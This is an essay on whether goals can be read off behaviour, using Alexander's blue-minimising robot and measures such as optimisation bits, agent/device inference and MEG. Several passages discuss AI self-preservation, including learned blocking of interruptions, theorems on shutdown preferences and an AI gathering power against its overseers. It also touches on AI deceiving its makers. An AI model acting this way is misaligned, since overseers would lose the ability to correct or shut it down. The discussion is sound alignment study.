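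A system that could forecast across different subjects would be different. Arbital describes a chain in which a chess move wins a game, the game wins a tournament, the prize money rents a car, and the car is used to fetch milk from the supermarket. A system that can follow this chain can also predict that something a programmer types could make it lose the tournament.

So Robot-1's behaviour is a poor test of whether something has a goal. The chess program plans but would fail the test. Alexander's original robot would pass if someone added a rule to fire at anyone who opens its control panel, even though it still wouldn't plan anything.

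Self-protection does not always require forecasts either. Arbital says that reasoning about strategies such as resisting shutdown generally relies on *at least* pseudoconsequentialism. But if a program that learns from rewards sometimes happens to block an interruption during training, and so keeps collecting rewards, it may learn to block interruptions in the same way that the *Pong* player learned to move its paddle. A program trained only on complete games of chess would have no chance to learn this, because none of its games were interrupted.

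Much the same reasoning applies to being switched off as to getting a new goal. The philosopher Elliott Thornley cites two theorems, one by Soares and colleagues and one of his own, according to which agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will usually have a preference about when they are shut down. These theorems concern preferences over trajectories, roughly the courses that an agent's existence could take. The chess program does not rank trajectories, so being unplugged is neither good nor bad by its scores.

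People are an awkward case for Omohundro's argument, because they plan across many subjects and still let their goals change. A reader of Alexander's post imagined a hunter-gatherer who studies rationality to become a better hunter and ends up wanting to abolish poverty in a distant country. Another replied that hunting had only ever been a means to what the man really wanted, contentment and pride in himself and his family. If so, his basic goal has survived. But even if it hasn't, the story is compatible with the argument, because a planner can defend its goal only against changes it foresees, and the hunter did not foresee what his studies would do to him.

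### Is software without a goal safe?

One of Alexander's readers concluded from the robot that an AI might try to take over the world only if it had a true goal function, and that many useful advances in AI would carry no such risk. The reader argued that nobody needs to worry about TurboTax, a program for filling in tax returns, because it has no general goal of maximising the number of completed tax forms.

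This is surely right about tax software. TurboTax doesn't forecast what the world would be like with more tax forms in it. But a lack of goals removes only the danger that a system will look for ways around the people trying to stop it. Alexander says his robot has no goal, yet it will shoot a child in a blue coat. It won't look for a way to stop someone in grey overalls from walking up behind it and taking out the battery.

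Another reader objected to looking for goals only in the program as a whole. Software that runs a paperclip factory may have no goal of making paperclips, while a component inside it powerfully optimises for something else, harming both paperclip production and people. The reply was that smarter software need not be like this. Automatic translation might become nearly as good as human translation within a few years without acquiring any goals, because a "smarter" algorithm just exploits more properties of its input. The objector answered that translators were safe because neither they nor any of their components were intelligent. He was also not much reassured by a program's inability to modify itself, because a program that is good at designing algorithms and has somewhere to run them can build another program.

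Translation is a less clear example than it seemed in 2011. Machines now translate very well, but many people translate with general language models that also write computer programs.

The objector described a possibility but had no example of such a component. It would be dangerous if it could forecast the outside world and its choices had some effect there. Alexander's side module has goals and a good model of the world, but it is harmless because it controls nothing. A chess engine inside a larger program might control a great deal, but it forecasts only chess.

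According to Arbital, optimising anything hard enough may produce such components. Natural selection makes no forecasts, but it selected so strongly for reproduction that it eventually produced humans, who do. This is a single case that took billions of years, so it proves little about software. Finding out whether training has put planners inside today's neural networks requires experiments on the networks themselves.

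According to Arbital, designers also probably can't easily avoid the problem by building systems that do not act on forecasts. An AI that closely imitates a person has to reproduce the person's planning internally. Many proposals for using a system that only answers questions involve asking it for a plan and having people carry the plan out. Its forecasts then still select what happens in the world, even though the system seems safer because it can't act directly.

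## What does it mean to steer the world across contexts?

Yudkowsky complained that the robot doesn't steer the universe anywhere in particular once the context changes. The idea behind this complaint appears in William James's *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), which compares iron filings with Romeo. Filings fly straight to a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card and never go round the edge. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way round. The filings' path is fixed, and whether they arrive depends on accidents. With the lover, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed", and the path can change as much as it needs to.

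In the hologram room, Alexander's robot behaves like the filings. It fires at the same empty spot on every visit, although a shot at the projector would remove the blue light.

James made the pursuit of future ends and the choice of means his test for the presence of mind. He also thought that in intelligent agents the idea of the end helps to produce the action, which is a claim about what happens inside the agent. Experiments he describes show how hard it is to infer that internal process from behaviour. Physiologists removed a frog's head and put acid on its right knee, and the frog wiped the acid off with its right foot. After they amputated that foot, the frog often used the left one. Eduard Pflüger and George Henry Lewes concluded that the leg moved for the purpose of removing the acid. They argued that if the acid merely set off the right leg, as a trigger fires one barrel of a shotgun,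 losing the right foot would not make the left leg move.

James declined to say whether they were right, and elsewhere noted that such frogs wipe themselves with almost the regularity of a jumping-jack. The spinal cord might contain a second reflex that starts if the skin still stings after the first one ends. The frog's success with the other foot shows that it can achieve the same outcome after one particular change, but doesn't show how.

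### The robot and its room as one system

A definition of steering has to specify the outcome, the starting points and the obstacles. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system in these terms, as one that tends to move from any of a large set of configurations (the basin of attraction) to a much smaller set (the target configurations), even when something disturbs it along the way. Its robustness is how many kinds of disturbance it can withstand, and how severe they can be, before it stops heading for the target.

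Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess of 1 and repeatedly moves the guess a little in the direction that brings its square closer to 2. If someone changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, the guess still ends at 1.414. The program he prints reaches 1.414 only from guesses within a limited basin of attraction, although Flint writes that any number will do. A guess of −1 goes to −1.414, and from 50 each step overshoots by more than the last.

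A group of builders shut in a chamber with bricks and a blueprint also qualifies, because if someone knocks down a wall at night, the builders rebuild it the next day. Billiard balls don't qualify, because nudging one while they are moving changes where they all come to rest. A bottle of water with its cap on doesn't qualify either. The cap keeps the water in, but nothing brings back a drop that is already outside, so the target is no smaller than the basin.

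Flint treats whatever does the work and whatever it works on as a single system. For Alexander's robot, that system is the robot and its room. Suppose the robot runs on a circular track, so that every ball that isn't hidden eventually comes into view. The target configurations are those with no blue balls. The basin contains every arrangement in which the robot works and no blue balls are hidden. If a visitor rolls in another blue ball, the robot destroys it on the next lap. By Flint's definition, the robot and its room are an optimising system, though a screen or a lens easily defeats it.

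Flint treats optimisation as a matter of degree. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley is a weak case, because a barrier on the slope will stop it. If an intelligent robot helps the ball down, the system can get past the barrier, but one wrong bit in the robot's memory could now disable it. A different small change could make the robot push the ball uphill. Flint calls this property retargetability, and the valley alone lacks it. Alexander's robot has it to some extent, because a programmer can change the colour it shoots at.

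Flint thinks there is often no answer to which part of a system does the optimising, just as there is no answer to whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. But the dispute here is about the robot, so we need some way to attribute optimisation to it. A reader of Flint's essay suggested asking whether adding an object to its surroundings turns them into an optimising system. Four blue balls in an otherwise empty room stay where they are until the robot arrives and then disappear, whereas four holograms remain with or without it.

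The definition is still broad, and it doesn't say how much smaller than the basin the target must be. *Defining optimization* raises two further difficulties. One can always claim that whatever a system ended up doing was its target, and simple cases like the ball in the valley are a boring kind of optimisation, while people usually apply the word to something surprising or impressive. A reviewer of Flint's essay argued that it leaves out learning. On this view, an agent must be able to steer a whole class of universes towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without that requirement, runaway global warming would belong in the same category as an AI system, since it too moves towards a particular state.

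### Counting in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to measure how small a target a system has hit. One ranks all the possible outcomes by the system's preferences and finds the share that are at least as good as the outcome it achieved. The score in bits is

−log₂(share of outcomes at least as good).

Each extra bit in the score halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of achieving the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least as good, so the share is a quarter and the score is 2 bits.

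Suppose a room has four blue patches, where a patch is any place that actually gives off blue light, whether it is a ball or a hologram. Each patch is either gone or still there at the end of the robot's visit, which makes 2⁴ = 16 possible outcomes. We weight these outcomes equally and rank those with fewer remaining patches as better.

| Patches removed | Outcomes at least as good | Score in bits |
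|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 of 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 of 16 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 11 of 16 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 15 of 16 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 16 of 16 | 0 |

In an ordinary room with four visible balls, the robot destroys them all and scores 4 bits. In a room with four holograms, it leaves all four in place and scores 0. When it wears the colour-inverting lens in a room with four blue balls, it ignores them and again scores 0. A planner with an accurate model would shoot the projectors in the second room and correct for the lens in the third, so it would score 4 bits each time.

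A single score is weak evidence of steering. If an earthquake smashed the four balls, the outcome would also score 4 bits, and with these weights chance alone would clear one room in sixteen. Clearing ten ordinary rooms in a row scores 40 bits, which hardly anyone would attribute to luck.

A low score can even be evidence that no optimiser was present. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that if every optimiser in some setting would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome suggests that none was present, although an outcome that good would rarely happen by chance. Likewise, if the planner never misses a patch, a room with one patch left was not its work, even though that result scores 1.68 bits.

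### The baseline and the list of rooms

Weighting the 16 outcomes equally assumes that each patch had an even chance of disappearing anyway, but balls don't behave that way. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore uses a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the system does nothing or takes some default action.

If each ball has a 1% chance of rolling down a drain during the visit, the chance that all four do so is 0.01⁴, or one in a hundred million, and the robot scores 26.6 bits for clearing the room. If the four blue things are soap bubbles, each with a 90% chance of bursting by itself, the chance that they all burst is 0.9⁴ = 0.66, and the robot scores only 0.6 bits, although it fires four shots in both cases.

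One commenter on the post argued that choosing this distribution is the whole problem. The commenter imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the scores are vastly different. Getting a taco is also easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so much of a person's score may depend on where they are.

Another commenter worried that the more an observer knows about a machine, the less its success will surprise them, until nothing counts as an optimiser. The reply was that the baseline describes the world *without* the optimiser, so knowing how the machine works doesn't affect it. This seems right, but someone still has to decide what to remove. If the robot crushes some balls under its wheels, removing the whole robot gives a different baseline from unplugging its laser.

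The score also depends on which rooms the observer includes. Averaged over the three rooms above, the robot gets 1.33 bits and the planner 4. In a thousand rooms, of which 998 are ordinary, one has holograms and one involves the lens, the robot averages 3.992, so an observer might reasonably treat the two machines as equals. Homeland Security would presumably care about the thousand-room average, while Yudkowsky's remark about changes of context is closer to the three-room average. Neither list of rooms is neutral. A room with four blue lamps that no laser can damage would distinguish the machines no better than an ordinary room, since both machines would score 0.

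Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", so it requires optimising in more than one domain. When a commenter objected that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals, he answered that he didn't mean bits of optimisation in some arbitrary domain.

### A maze walker without a map

How much variety can a system handle without predicting anything? A walker in a maze can follow the simple rule of keeping its right hand on the wall. At each square it turns right if it can, otherwise goes straight if it can, otherwise turns left, and at a dead end it turns around.

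In a maze without loops, this rule always leads to the exit. Every wall connects to the outer wall, so a walker that follows the walls passes through every corridor once in each direction before it repeats its path. A four-by-four maze without loops has 15 openings between squares, so the walker reaches every square within 30 steps. There are 100,352 such mazes, and the rule solves all of them from any starting square. The walker still gets out if someone moves it to another square or shifts a wall without creating a loop.

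In Flint's terms, the walker has an enormous basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which it reaches its target, and the target is a single square. The walker stores no map and predicts nothing, so it steers without a world model, as a bacterium does when it swims towards food.

Following a wall with the right hand can fail in a maze with loops. In a three-by-three maze with a solid block in the middle, the other eight squares form a ring, and the exit is in the outer wall. A walker that starts with its right hand on the block circles clockwise forever, passing the exit on its left every eight steps. If it had started facing the other way, with its right hand on the outer wall, it would have left within one lap.

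A designer can extend the rule so that the walker also keeps count of its left and right turns and uses the count to decide when to leave a wall. The walker can then escape from mazes with blocks like this one, still without a map. So there is no fixed point at which systems without a model fail, and one failure does not show that the system needed prediction to succeed.

The walker cannot use the same knowledge for a different purpose, such as fetching a key from one corner before leaving by another, or taking the shortest way out. A walker with an accurate map could do both. It could see, for example, that a door three squares to its left was closer than the one its hand would eventually lead it to.

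### Wanting in the behaviourist sense

In a 2021 debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky used a cat hunting a mouse as one example of steering. The cat finds movements that end with the mouse in its paws, even when its surroundings vary. But it is hard to point to the part of its brain that does this. When the cat misses, many parts of its brain change a little, and those parts later help produce better movements without a new search.

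Another participant found the term "steering" ambiguous. It could mean that a system reaches an outcome from many situations that outsiders can imagine, or that the system itself considers various possibilities and chooses among them. Yudkowsky suggested setting the second meaning aside at first and thinking about the work, meaning the outcomes that a system reliably brings about, before thinking about the engine. In his remark about the robot, however, he had started from the missing engine and concluded that the robot did not steer.

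On the participant's reading, Yudkowsky's substantive claim is that anything very good at bringing about outcomes must choose its actions by predicting their consequences, or be the product of something that did. Fires and black holes seem to be exceptions. Perhaps the claim should cover only some systems, for example those that one can retarget in Flint's sense. The walker would then be a doubtful case, because its rule leads it to whatever exit the maze has and contains no setting for a destination.

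Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*, states the purely behavioural idea most directly. A system wants an outcome in this sense if it causes that outcome from many different starting setups and despite many different obstacles. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to talk about a blender's goals, whatever its internal workings, if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Soares makes no claim about feelings or mechanisms, and he treats wanting as a matter of degree.

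By this definition, the walker wants to reach the exit, at least in mazes without loops, and the robot on its track slightly wants the room to be free of blue balls. Both meet the definition to a much lesser degree than the blender, which gets past several unrelated obstacles.

At the time, AI systems were poor at long projects and showed little behaviour that looked like wanting. Soares used the definition to argue that these were almost the same fact. A long project in a complicated world runs into surprises, and a system that changes its target after every surprise will not finish it. He added that the target a system sticks to need not be the one its training rewarded.

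Critics doubted that the connection is so tight, because a project might succeed with a language model that only ever answers one question at a time. Someone could describe the latest obstacle to the model every morning, ask for the next step, and carry it out. The reply was that the person and the model should be treated as one system, because together they keep returning to their target. This is a fair reply if the question is what will happen to the project, but it doesn't show that the model would do anything to rescue the project if the person stopped asking.

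Soares gave a long series of books with plenty of foreshadowing as an example of a hard task. One critic answered that a writer can decide what will happen, note it down, and then add hints while writing the earlier chapters, so the notes keep the work on course and the writer doesn't need a general habit of overcoming obstacles. A later reviewer accepted that long-horizon ability and persistence go together, but thought the point was old. The reviewer added that a system could want both to finish a project and to act with integrity, and that integrity might take priority when the two conflict.

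### Does the outcome have to be distant?

Some of these critics thought Yudkowsky expected advanced AI to care only about how things eventually turn out. One critic gave the example of an AI that wants a particular person to end up with power. Its best plan might be to lock her up somewhere safe, gather power for itself and hand it over to her later. That plan would fail if the AI wanted her to have power *throughout*, because she would have none while locked up. The critic regarded this second desire as not purely about outcomes, and hoped that such desires would make an AI less inclined to resist its overseers.

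Defenders replied that both desires concern consequences, and that Yudkowsky had never limited the idea to the far future. They pointed out that a person can care about consequences and still spend money at a theme park today instead of saving it. The critic withdrew the claim about Yudkowsky's opinion but kept the distinction.

The thermostat example supports the defenders' use of the word, since a thermostat brings about a particular condition without working towards a final state. Distance in time still matters because more can go wrong in a year than in a minute, but the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty. Soares grants that a chess program shows a kind of wanting, since it steers the board towards checkmate however its opponent plays, but the only surprises it has to handle are legal chess moves.

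But if outcomes can include everything that happens along the way, steering becomes too easy to find. Alexander's robot gets a perfect score in all three rooms if the best histories are those in which the laser fires whenever the camera's image is blue enough. Nesov ruled out this kind of goal because it only restates the action.

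## Can a goal be read off from observed behaviour?

Alexander's robot always follows its program. An observer can therefore define a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which all the robot's actions follow the program, and 0 to every other history. The robot then gets the highest possible utility wherever it goes. But the same method works for a stone or a bottle cap, so the observer learns nothing about any of them by using it.

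This function does not describe a wish to follow the program. Suppose the robot instead got one point for every step on which it followed the program. In front of a blue mirror, the program makes it fire, which would wreck the robot and stop it from earning more points. A machine that maximised points would depart from the program once and go on collecting points for years. Alexander's robot fires, so it does not maximise this total. An observer could make the scoring fit the robot's behaviour by making each step worth a third as much as the one before. All later steps together would then be worth only half as much as the present one (1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2), so firing would give the highest total. With enough freedom to adjust the scores, the observer can always find a function that fits.

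### Shah's twitching robot

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this point in 2018 to criticise an argument about advanced AI. The argument starts from the losses that inconsistent preferences can cause. For example, a collector who starts with coin A and will pay £1 to swap A for B, £1 to swap B for C, and £1 to swap C for A can end up with her original coin and £3 less. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the average value of some utility function. Some people concluded that a very capable AI would avoid losses like the collector's, would therefore maximise a utility function, and would therefore pursue goals.

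Shah rejected the last step. His example, which Fernandez retells in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, is a robot that just twitches. It perfectly maximises a function that gives 1 to whatever its twitches actually cause and 0 to anything else they might have caused. But it doesn't want to twitch for as long as possible, and it will do nothing to protect its power supply. Shah agreed that a clever machine with that goal would be dangerous. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the general point that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could rate that history above all others. Even the collector is coherent if she most prefers a history in which she makes those three swaps.

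One reader answered that coherence arguments do have content if they assume that an agent won't hand over unlimited money for nothing. Another suggested restricting how far a utility function may depend on the course of history. Either assumption would rule out the collector's odd taste for swapping, but both concern what the agent cares about, and neither comes from the theorem. Shah agreed that nobody would build an AI with a really weird utility function, but pointed out that this is a fact about the people who build AIs and does not follow from coherence.

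Grace (2021) disagrees with Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She calls a system goal-directed if it consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and she argues that coherence pushes systems towards goal-directedness. Such a pressure would affect what systems become over time, but it would not help an observer decide whether the robot already has a goal.

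### Short descriptions and good predictions

Fernandez accepted Shah's logic but objected that the function that fits the twitching robot, like the overfitted goals Alexander rejected, is useless for predicting what the robot will do next. Fernandez compared this kind of explanation to saying that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it.

He proposed that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as maximising some utility function. "Best" can mean quickest. It is much easier to predict a chess program by asking what move one would make to win than by working through its code by hand. "Best" can also mean shortest. A program that predicts the twitching robot can just print "twitch" repeatedly. A program that made the same prediction by modelling the whole world and picking the action with the highest utility would be longer and no more accurate.

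The result for Alexander's robot is much the same as for the twitching one. Its program is only a few lines long. The trivial utility function has to contain those lines, and the observer needs further code to maximise it. "It wants fewer blue objects" is shorter, but to predict anything from it the observer has to add a model of lasers, balls and rooms, and will still be wrong about how the robot responds to the hologram.

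Shah replied that the proposal "proves too much" as an argument about the dangers of AI. Many people can best predict a laptop by imagining that it has a goal, but they need not fear that it will take over the world. This is a good objection to the "quickest" version, which depends on what the observer knows. It has less force against the "shortest" version, because the shortest program that predicts a laptop does not depend on who owns it. The program's length varies with the programming language, but for any two languages the difference is at most a fixed constant. Another commenter pointed out that a mouse also has goals and is harmless, so danger must depend on how powerful an optimiser the best description contains.

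Finding out whether a new AI is best described as maximising something requires predicting how it would behave and comparing this with what various maximisers would do. Anyone who can do that can probably find out directly whether the AI would deceive its makers, without deciding whether it has a goal.

### Goals and mistakes

When the robot fires at a hologram, it may have a different goal from the one the observer attributed to it, or it may have that goal and be making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot settle such questions, even if the observer prefers simple explanations.

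They were thinking of machines that try to learn what people want by watching them. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which scores actions in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into a policy *π*, so that *p*(*R*) = *π*. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise.

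Any reward function at all is then compatible with the policy, because there is always some planner that turns the one into the other. For Alexander's robot, the observer could choose any of these pairs:

| What the robot wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| Fewer blue objects | Sensibly, except that it takes holograms for objects |
| To do whatever its program says | It always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
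| Nothing | It runs its program whatever the reward |
| To do anything except what its program says | It always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Preferring simpler pairs gives little reason to choose the sensible pair over the last three, even though those three look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. Applying a planner to a reward function takes very little code, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy it produces. Building each of the last three pairs from the policy also takes very little code, so they are about as simple as any pair can be.

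Simplicity also fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite. If the sign of the rewards is reversed and the planner minimises instead of maximises, the behaviour stays the same and the description is barely longer. For example, if a man runs for his train every morning and usually catches it, the explanation that he wants to miss it and acts against that goal is almost as simple as the explanation that he wants to catch it.

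The claim that the sensible pair is *more* complex than the others is less certain. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this about people, and their argument is mostly qualitative. For example, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of a social security number change what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include many such details. It would also have to identify which of her choices were mistakes, and people from different cultures disagree about that.

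Part of Fernandez's proposal still holds. The shortest program that predicts a strong chess player may well search through moves and score the results, and finding it would teach an observer something about how to predict the player. But the observer could not work out from the program's length whether to describe the player as trying to get high scores, or as trying to get low scores and being remarkably bad at it. To choose between these descriptions, the observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, such as the assumption that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want. They think people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about what someone else wants.

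### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett makes the assumption of rationality openly and judges it by its results. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, quote his distinction between two ways of predicting a thing. On the physical stance, one uses the laws of physics and what one knows of how the thing is made. On the intentional stance, one treats it "as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires, and works out what such an agent would do. For Dennett, a system has a goal if the intentional stance predicts it well. (He also describes a design stance, which predicts a thing from what its maker built it to do.)

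The intentional stance adds nothing to an explanation of how a stone falls. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola rather than some other path, whereas Newton's laws give the path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case because "it heats when the temperature is below the setting" and "it wants the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple and usually lead to the same predictions.

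Orseau and colleagues' third example comes from AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. One of its neural networks picks a move from the current position, and it plays at a high level even without AlphaGo's usual search. A mechanical description of the network would be little more than a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at go" is short and lets us predict a great deal. So the intentional stance can suit a system that merely reacts. By this standard, Alexander's opponent in *Civilization IV* would have a goal too.

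### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. A "device" in their sense is a system that one describes by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" is one that one describes by what it optimises. The observer starts by giving the two descriptions equal probability, and then uses Bayes' rule to revise these figures in the light of the system's actions. If *M_g* is the probability that the agent description gave to those actions, and *M_d* the probability that the device description gave to them, then

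*P*(agent) = *M_g* / (*M_g* + *M_d*).

Each description is an average over many hypotheses. In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under each agent hypothesis, the triangle is heading for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some rate of error. Each device hypothesis is a table that gives a move for each combination of the triangle's last move and the kind of square in front of it. Six kinds of square and four possible last moves make 24 combinations, so there are 4²⁴ possible tables, or nearly 300 trillion.

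The calculation favoured an agent by about 940 to 1 when the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, and a device by more than 200 million to 1 when it ran in circles for 25 steps. Mistakes did not rule out a goal. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, was still classed as an agent, because a device following a fixed table would have been even less likely to get there.

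A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device because the turning rule predicted its moves better than any of the four goals did, even though one can describe it as wanting to avoid walls. The maze walker that keeps its right hand on the wall would probably also be classified as a device, even if the exit were on the list of goals, because a planner heading for the exit would not walk into dead ends. Soares's definition, by contrast, counts the walker as wanting to get out, because it depends on whether a system reaches an outcome rather than on whether assuming that the system aims at the outcome predicts how it moves.

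Whether an observer classifies a system as an agent or a device also depends on the hypotheses the observer allows. In one example, a triangle set off towards one balloon, then changed course and went to another. The observer classified it as an agent if agents could occasionally change goals. But if every agent had to keep a single goal throughout, describing the triangle as a device predicted its movement better.

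The same calculation shows which observations of Alexander's robot are informative. Suppose the device hypothesis is that it fires whenever the blue value passes the threshold, and the agent hypothesis is that it wants fewer blue objects and knows about holograms. Each allows a 1% chance of error. Under both hypotheses the robot should shoot the ball in an ordinary room, so watching it do so in a thousand such rooms leaves the odds at 1 to 1. The probability that it fires at a hologram is 0.99 under the device hypothesis and 0.01 under the agent hypothesis, so if it fires, the odds become 99 to 1 for a device. If it fires at a second hologram, they become 9,801 to 1. An observer who has seen only ordinary rooms has no evidence about which hypothesis is true, and can't predict what the robot will do in the hologram room.

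If the observer allows every possible program as a device, one of those programs contains a planner and a goal and behaves exactly like the agent. This program is only somewhat longer than the agent description, so the agent description can never have more than a fixed advantage over the device description. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run, which weakens this effect.

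### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Orseau and colleagues' calculation gives a probability that a system is an agent. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead measure how strongly a system's behaviour points to a particular goal. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a utility function *U* than by guessing at random. They call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

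*MEG_U*(*π*) = max over *π′* of *E_π* [ Σ_*D* ( log *π′*(*D* | *Pa_D*) − log (1/|dom(*D*)|) ) ].

Here *π* is the system's actual policy, *D* is one of its decisions, *Pa_D* is the inputs to that decision, such as the system's observations, and |dom(*D*)| is the number of options it has. The policy *π′* is the observer's model of how something pursuing *U* would behave. The term log *π′*(*D* | *Pa_D*) is high when the model gave a high probability to the action the system took. The observer subtracts log (1/|dom(*D*)|), the score for treating all the options as equally likely. The sum runs over all the decisions, and *E_π* is the average over the situations and actions that the actual policy produces.

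A clumsy system can have a goal too, so MacDermott and colleagues do not assume that the system pursues its goal perfectly. For every average utility that some policy could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it. "Maximum entropy" refers to this randomness, which avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and its level of skill. "Max over *π′*" means that the observer uses whichever level of skill gives the best predictions.

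"Measuring Goal-Directedness" gives the example of a mouse that can smell whether some cheese is to its left or its right, and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The best model of the mouse predicts that it goes towards the cheese with the same probability. With natural logarithms, the model's predictions score −0.50 on average, against −0.69 for random guessing. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has a MEG of 0.69. With logarithms to base 2, the two mice have MEGs of 0.28 bits and 1 bit.

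The formula becomes simple if there are two actions and the better one always beats the worse one by the same amount. The most random way to achieve a given average utility is then to pick the better action equally often in every situation. If the system picks the better action in a share *s* of situations, the best model does so with probability *s*, and the score in bits for each decision is

1 + *s* log₂ *s* + (1 − *s*) log₂ (1 − *s*).

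For *s* = 0.9 this is 1 − 0.137 − 0.332 = 0.53.

Suppose destroying a blue ball is worth 1 to Alexander's robot, wasting a shot −1, and driving on 0. The robot meets ten scenes equally often. Some contain a blue ball, some nothing blue, and some a hologram with its projector in plain view, so a planner could tell it from a ball. The robot chooses badly only at the holograms.

| Holograms among the ten scenes | Better action chosen | Score in bits |
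|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 of 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 9 of 10 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 5 of 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 |

The robot runs the same program in every row. With five holograms it scores no better than a coin-tossing machine, although its behaviour is regular. With ten it wastes every shot but gets the maximum score again, because always choosing the worse action is no more likely to happen by accident than always choosing the better one. MacDermott and colleagues note that one can give such a system a negative score instead. They also acknowledge that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they lead to different surroundings. They suggest that experiments that intervene on the system, like those of Kenton and colleagues, might separate real goals from accidental ones.

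The score also depends on what the observer counts as the robot's information. If there are five balls, one hologram and four scenes with nothing blue, and *Pa_D* is only the blue value instead of the whole image, the robot cannot tell a ball from the hologram. Firing at a high blue value gains 1 five times out of six and loses 1 once, so it is the better action. The robot therefore scores 1 bit instead of 0.53, because firing at the hologram now counts as a sensible response to poor information rather than a mistake.

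An observer who doesn't know the robot's goal can choose a set of variables and take the highest score for any utility function over them. The set has to exclude the robot's own actions, because otherwise every deterministic policy would get the maximum score for the "goal" of acting as it does. This is the trivial utility function again, which MacDermott and colleagues avoid by excluding actions.

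They tried the measure on a simulated four-by-ten grid with a cliff along the top and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. The more randomly the agent acted, the lower it scored. They then enlarged the target area from one square to as many as four, and a perfect agent's score for reaching it fell, because success in an easier task is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. But the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares, so its behaviour fitted the narrower goal of reaching those squares.

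One of their theorems is relevant to the difference between the designer's goal and the robot's. It implies that behaviour which serves a distant end only through some means will look at least as much like pursuit of the means as pursuit of the end. If the robot's shots are connected with the safety of the Department of Homeland Security's staff only through the number of blue objects, then the robot scores at least as high for some goal about blue objects as for any goal about safety.

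### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections concern systems that can't influence the result. If a grid contains no cheese, every route is equally good, so a mouse that wants cheese is no different from one that wanders at random. They conclude that the definition they criticise makes any agent goal-directed towards any outcome it can't influence.

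This objection is weak. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that MEG is 0 in such a case, and the natural reading of 0 is that the mouse's behaviour provides no evidence of the goal. MacDermott and colleagues state that a lack of evidence need not mean the goal is absent. In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed another remedy, which is to measure what a system can do and then see how far it uses that ability for a given task. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this could in theory deal with several of their examples, including a stone that wants cheese but can't move.

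Their point about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece or any piece, may want it now or later, or may only want to stop being hungry. However precisely the observer describes the goal, he can always add another condition and ask whether it is part of the goal. Experiments can distinguish between some of these goals, as the screen and the lens did between the number of blue objects and the amount of blue in the robot's image. But no finite set of experiments can distinguish between all of them, so the observer has to decide which goals are worth testing.

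They also consider two mice that want the same cheese and watch each other. Each mouse's decision depends on the other's, so the causal diagram contains a loop, and MEG is defined only for diagrams without loops. Game theory offers ways around this, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The problem doesn't arise for a robot alone in a room of blue balls, but it would if the people in blue uniforms learned to dodge the robot.

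The two sides are closer than the title suggests. Orseau and colleagues call their definition relative and say that the answer depends on the observer's knowledge and biases. MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. Rajcic and Søgaard do not call such measures fundamentally misguided, and ask researchers to state their assumptions. Once an observer has fixed the scenes, the options, the robot's information and the utility function, the score can be calculated, and another observer who makes the same choices will get the same number. But neither observer can infer from that number a goal that the robot has regardless of those choices.

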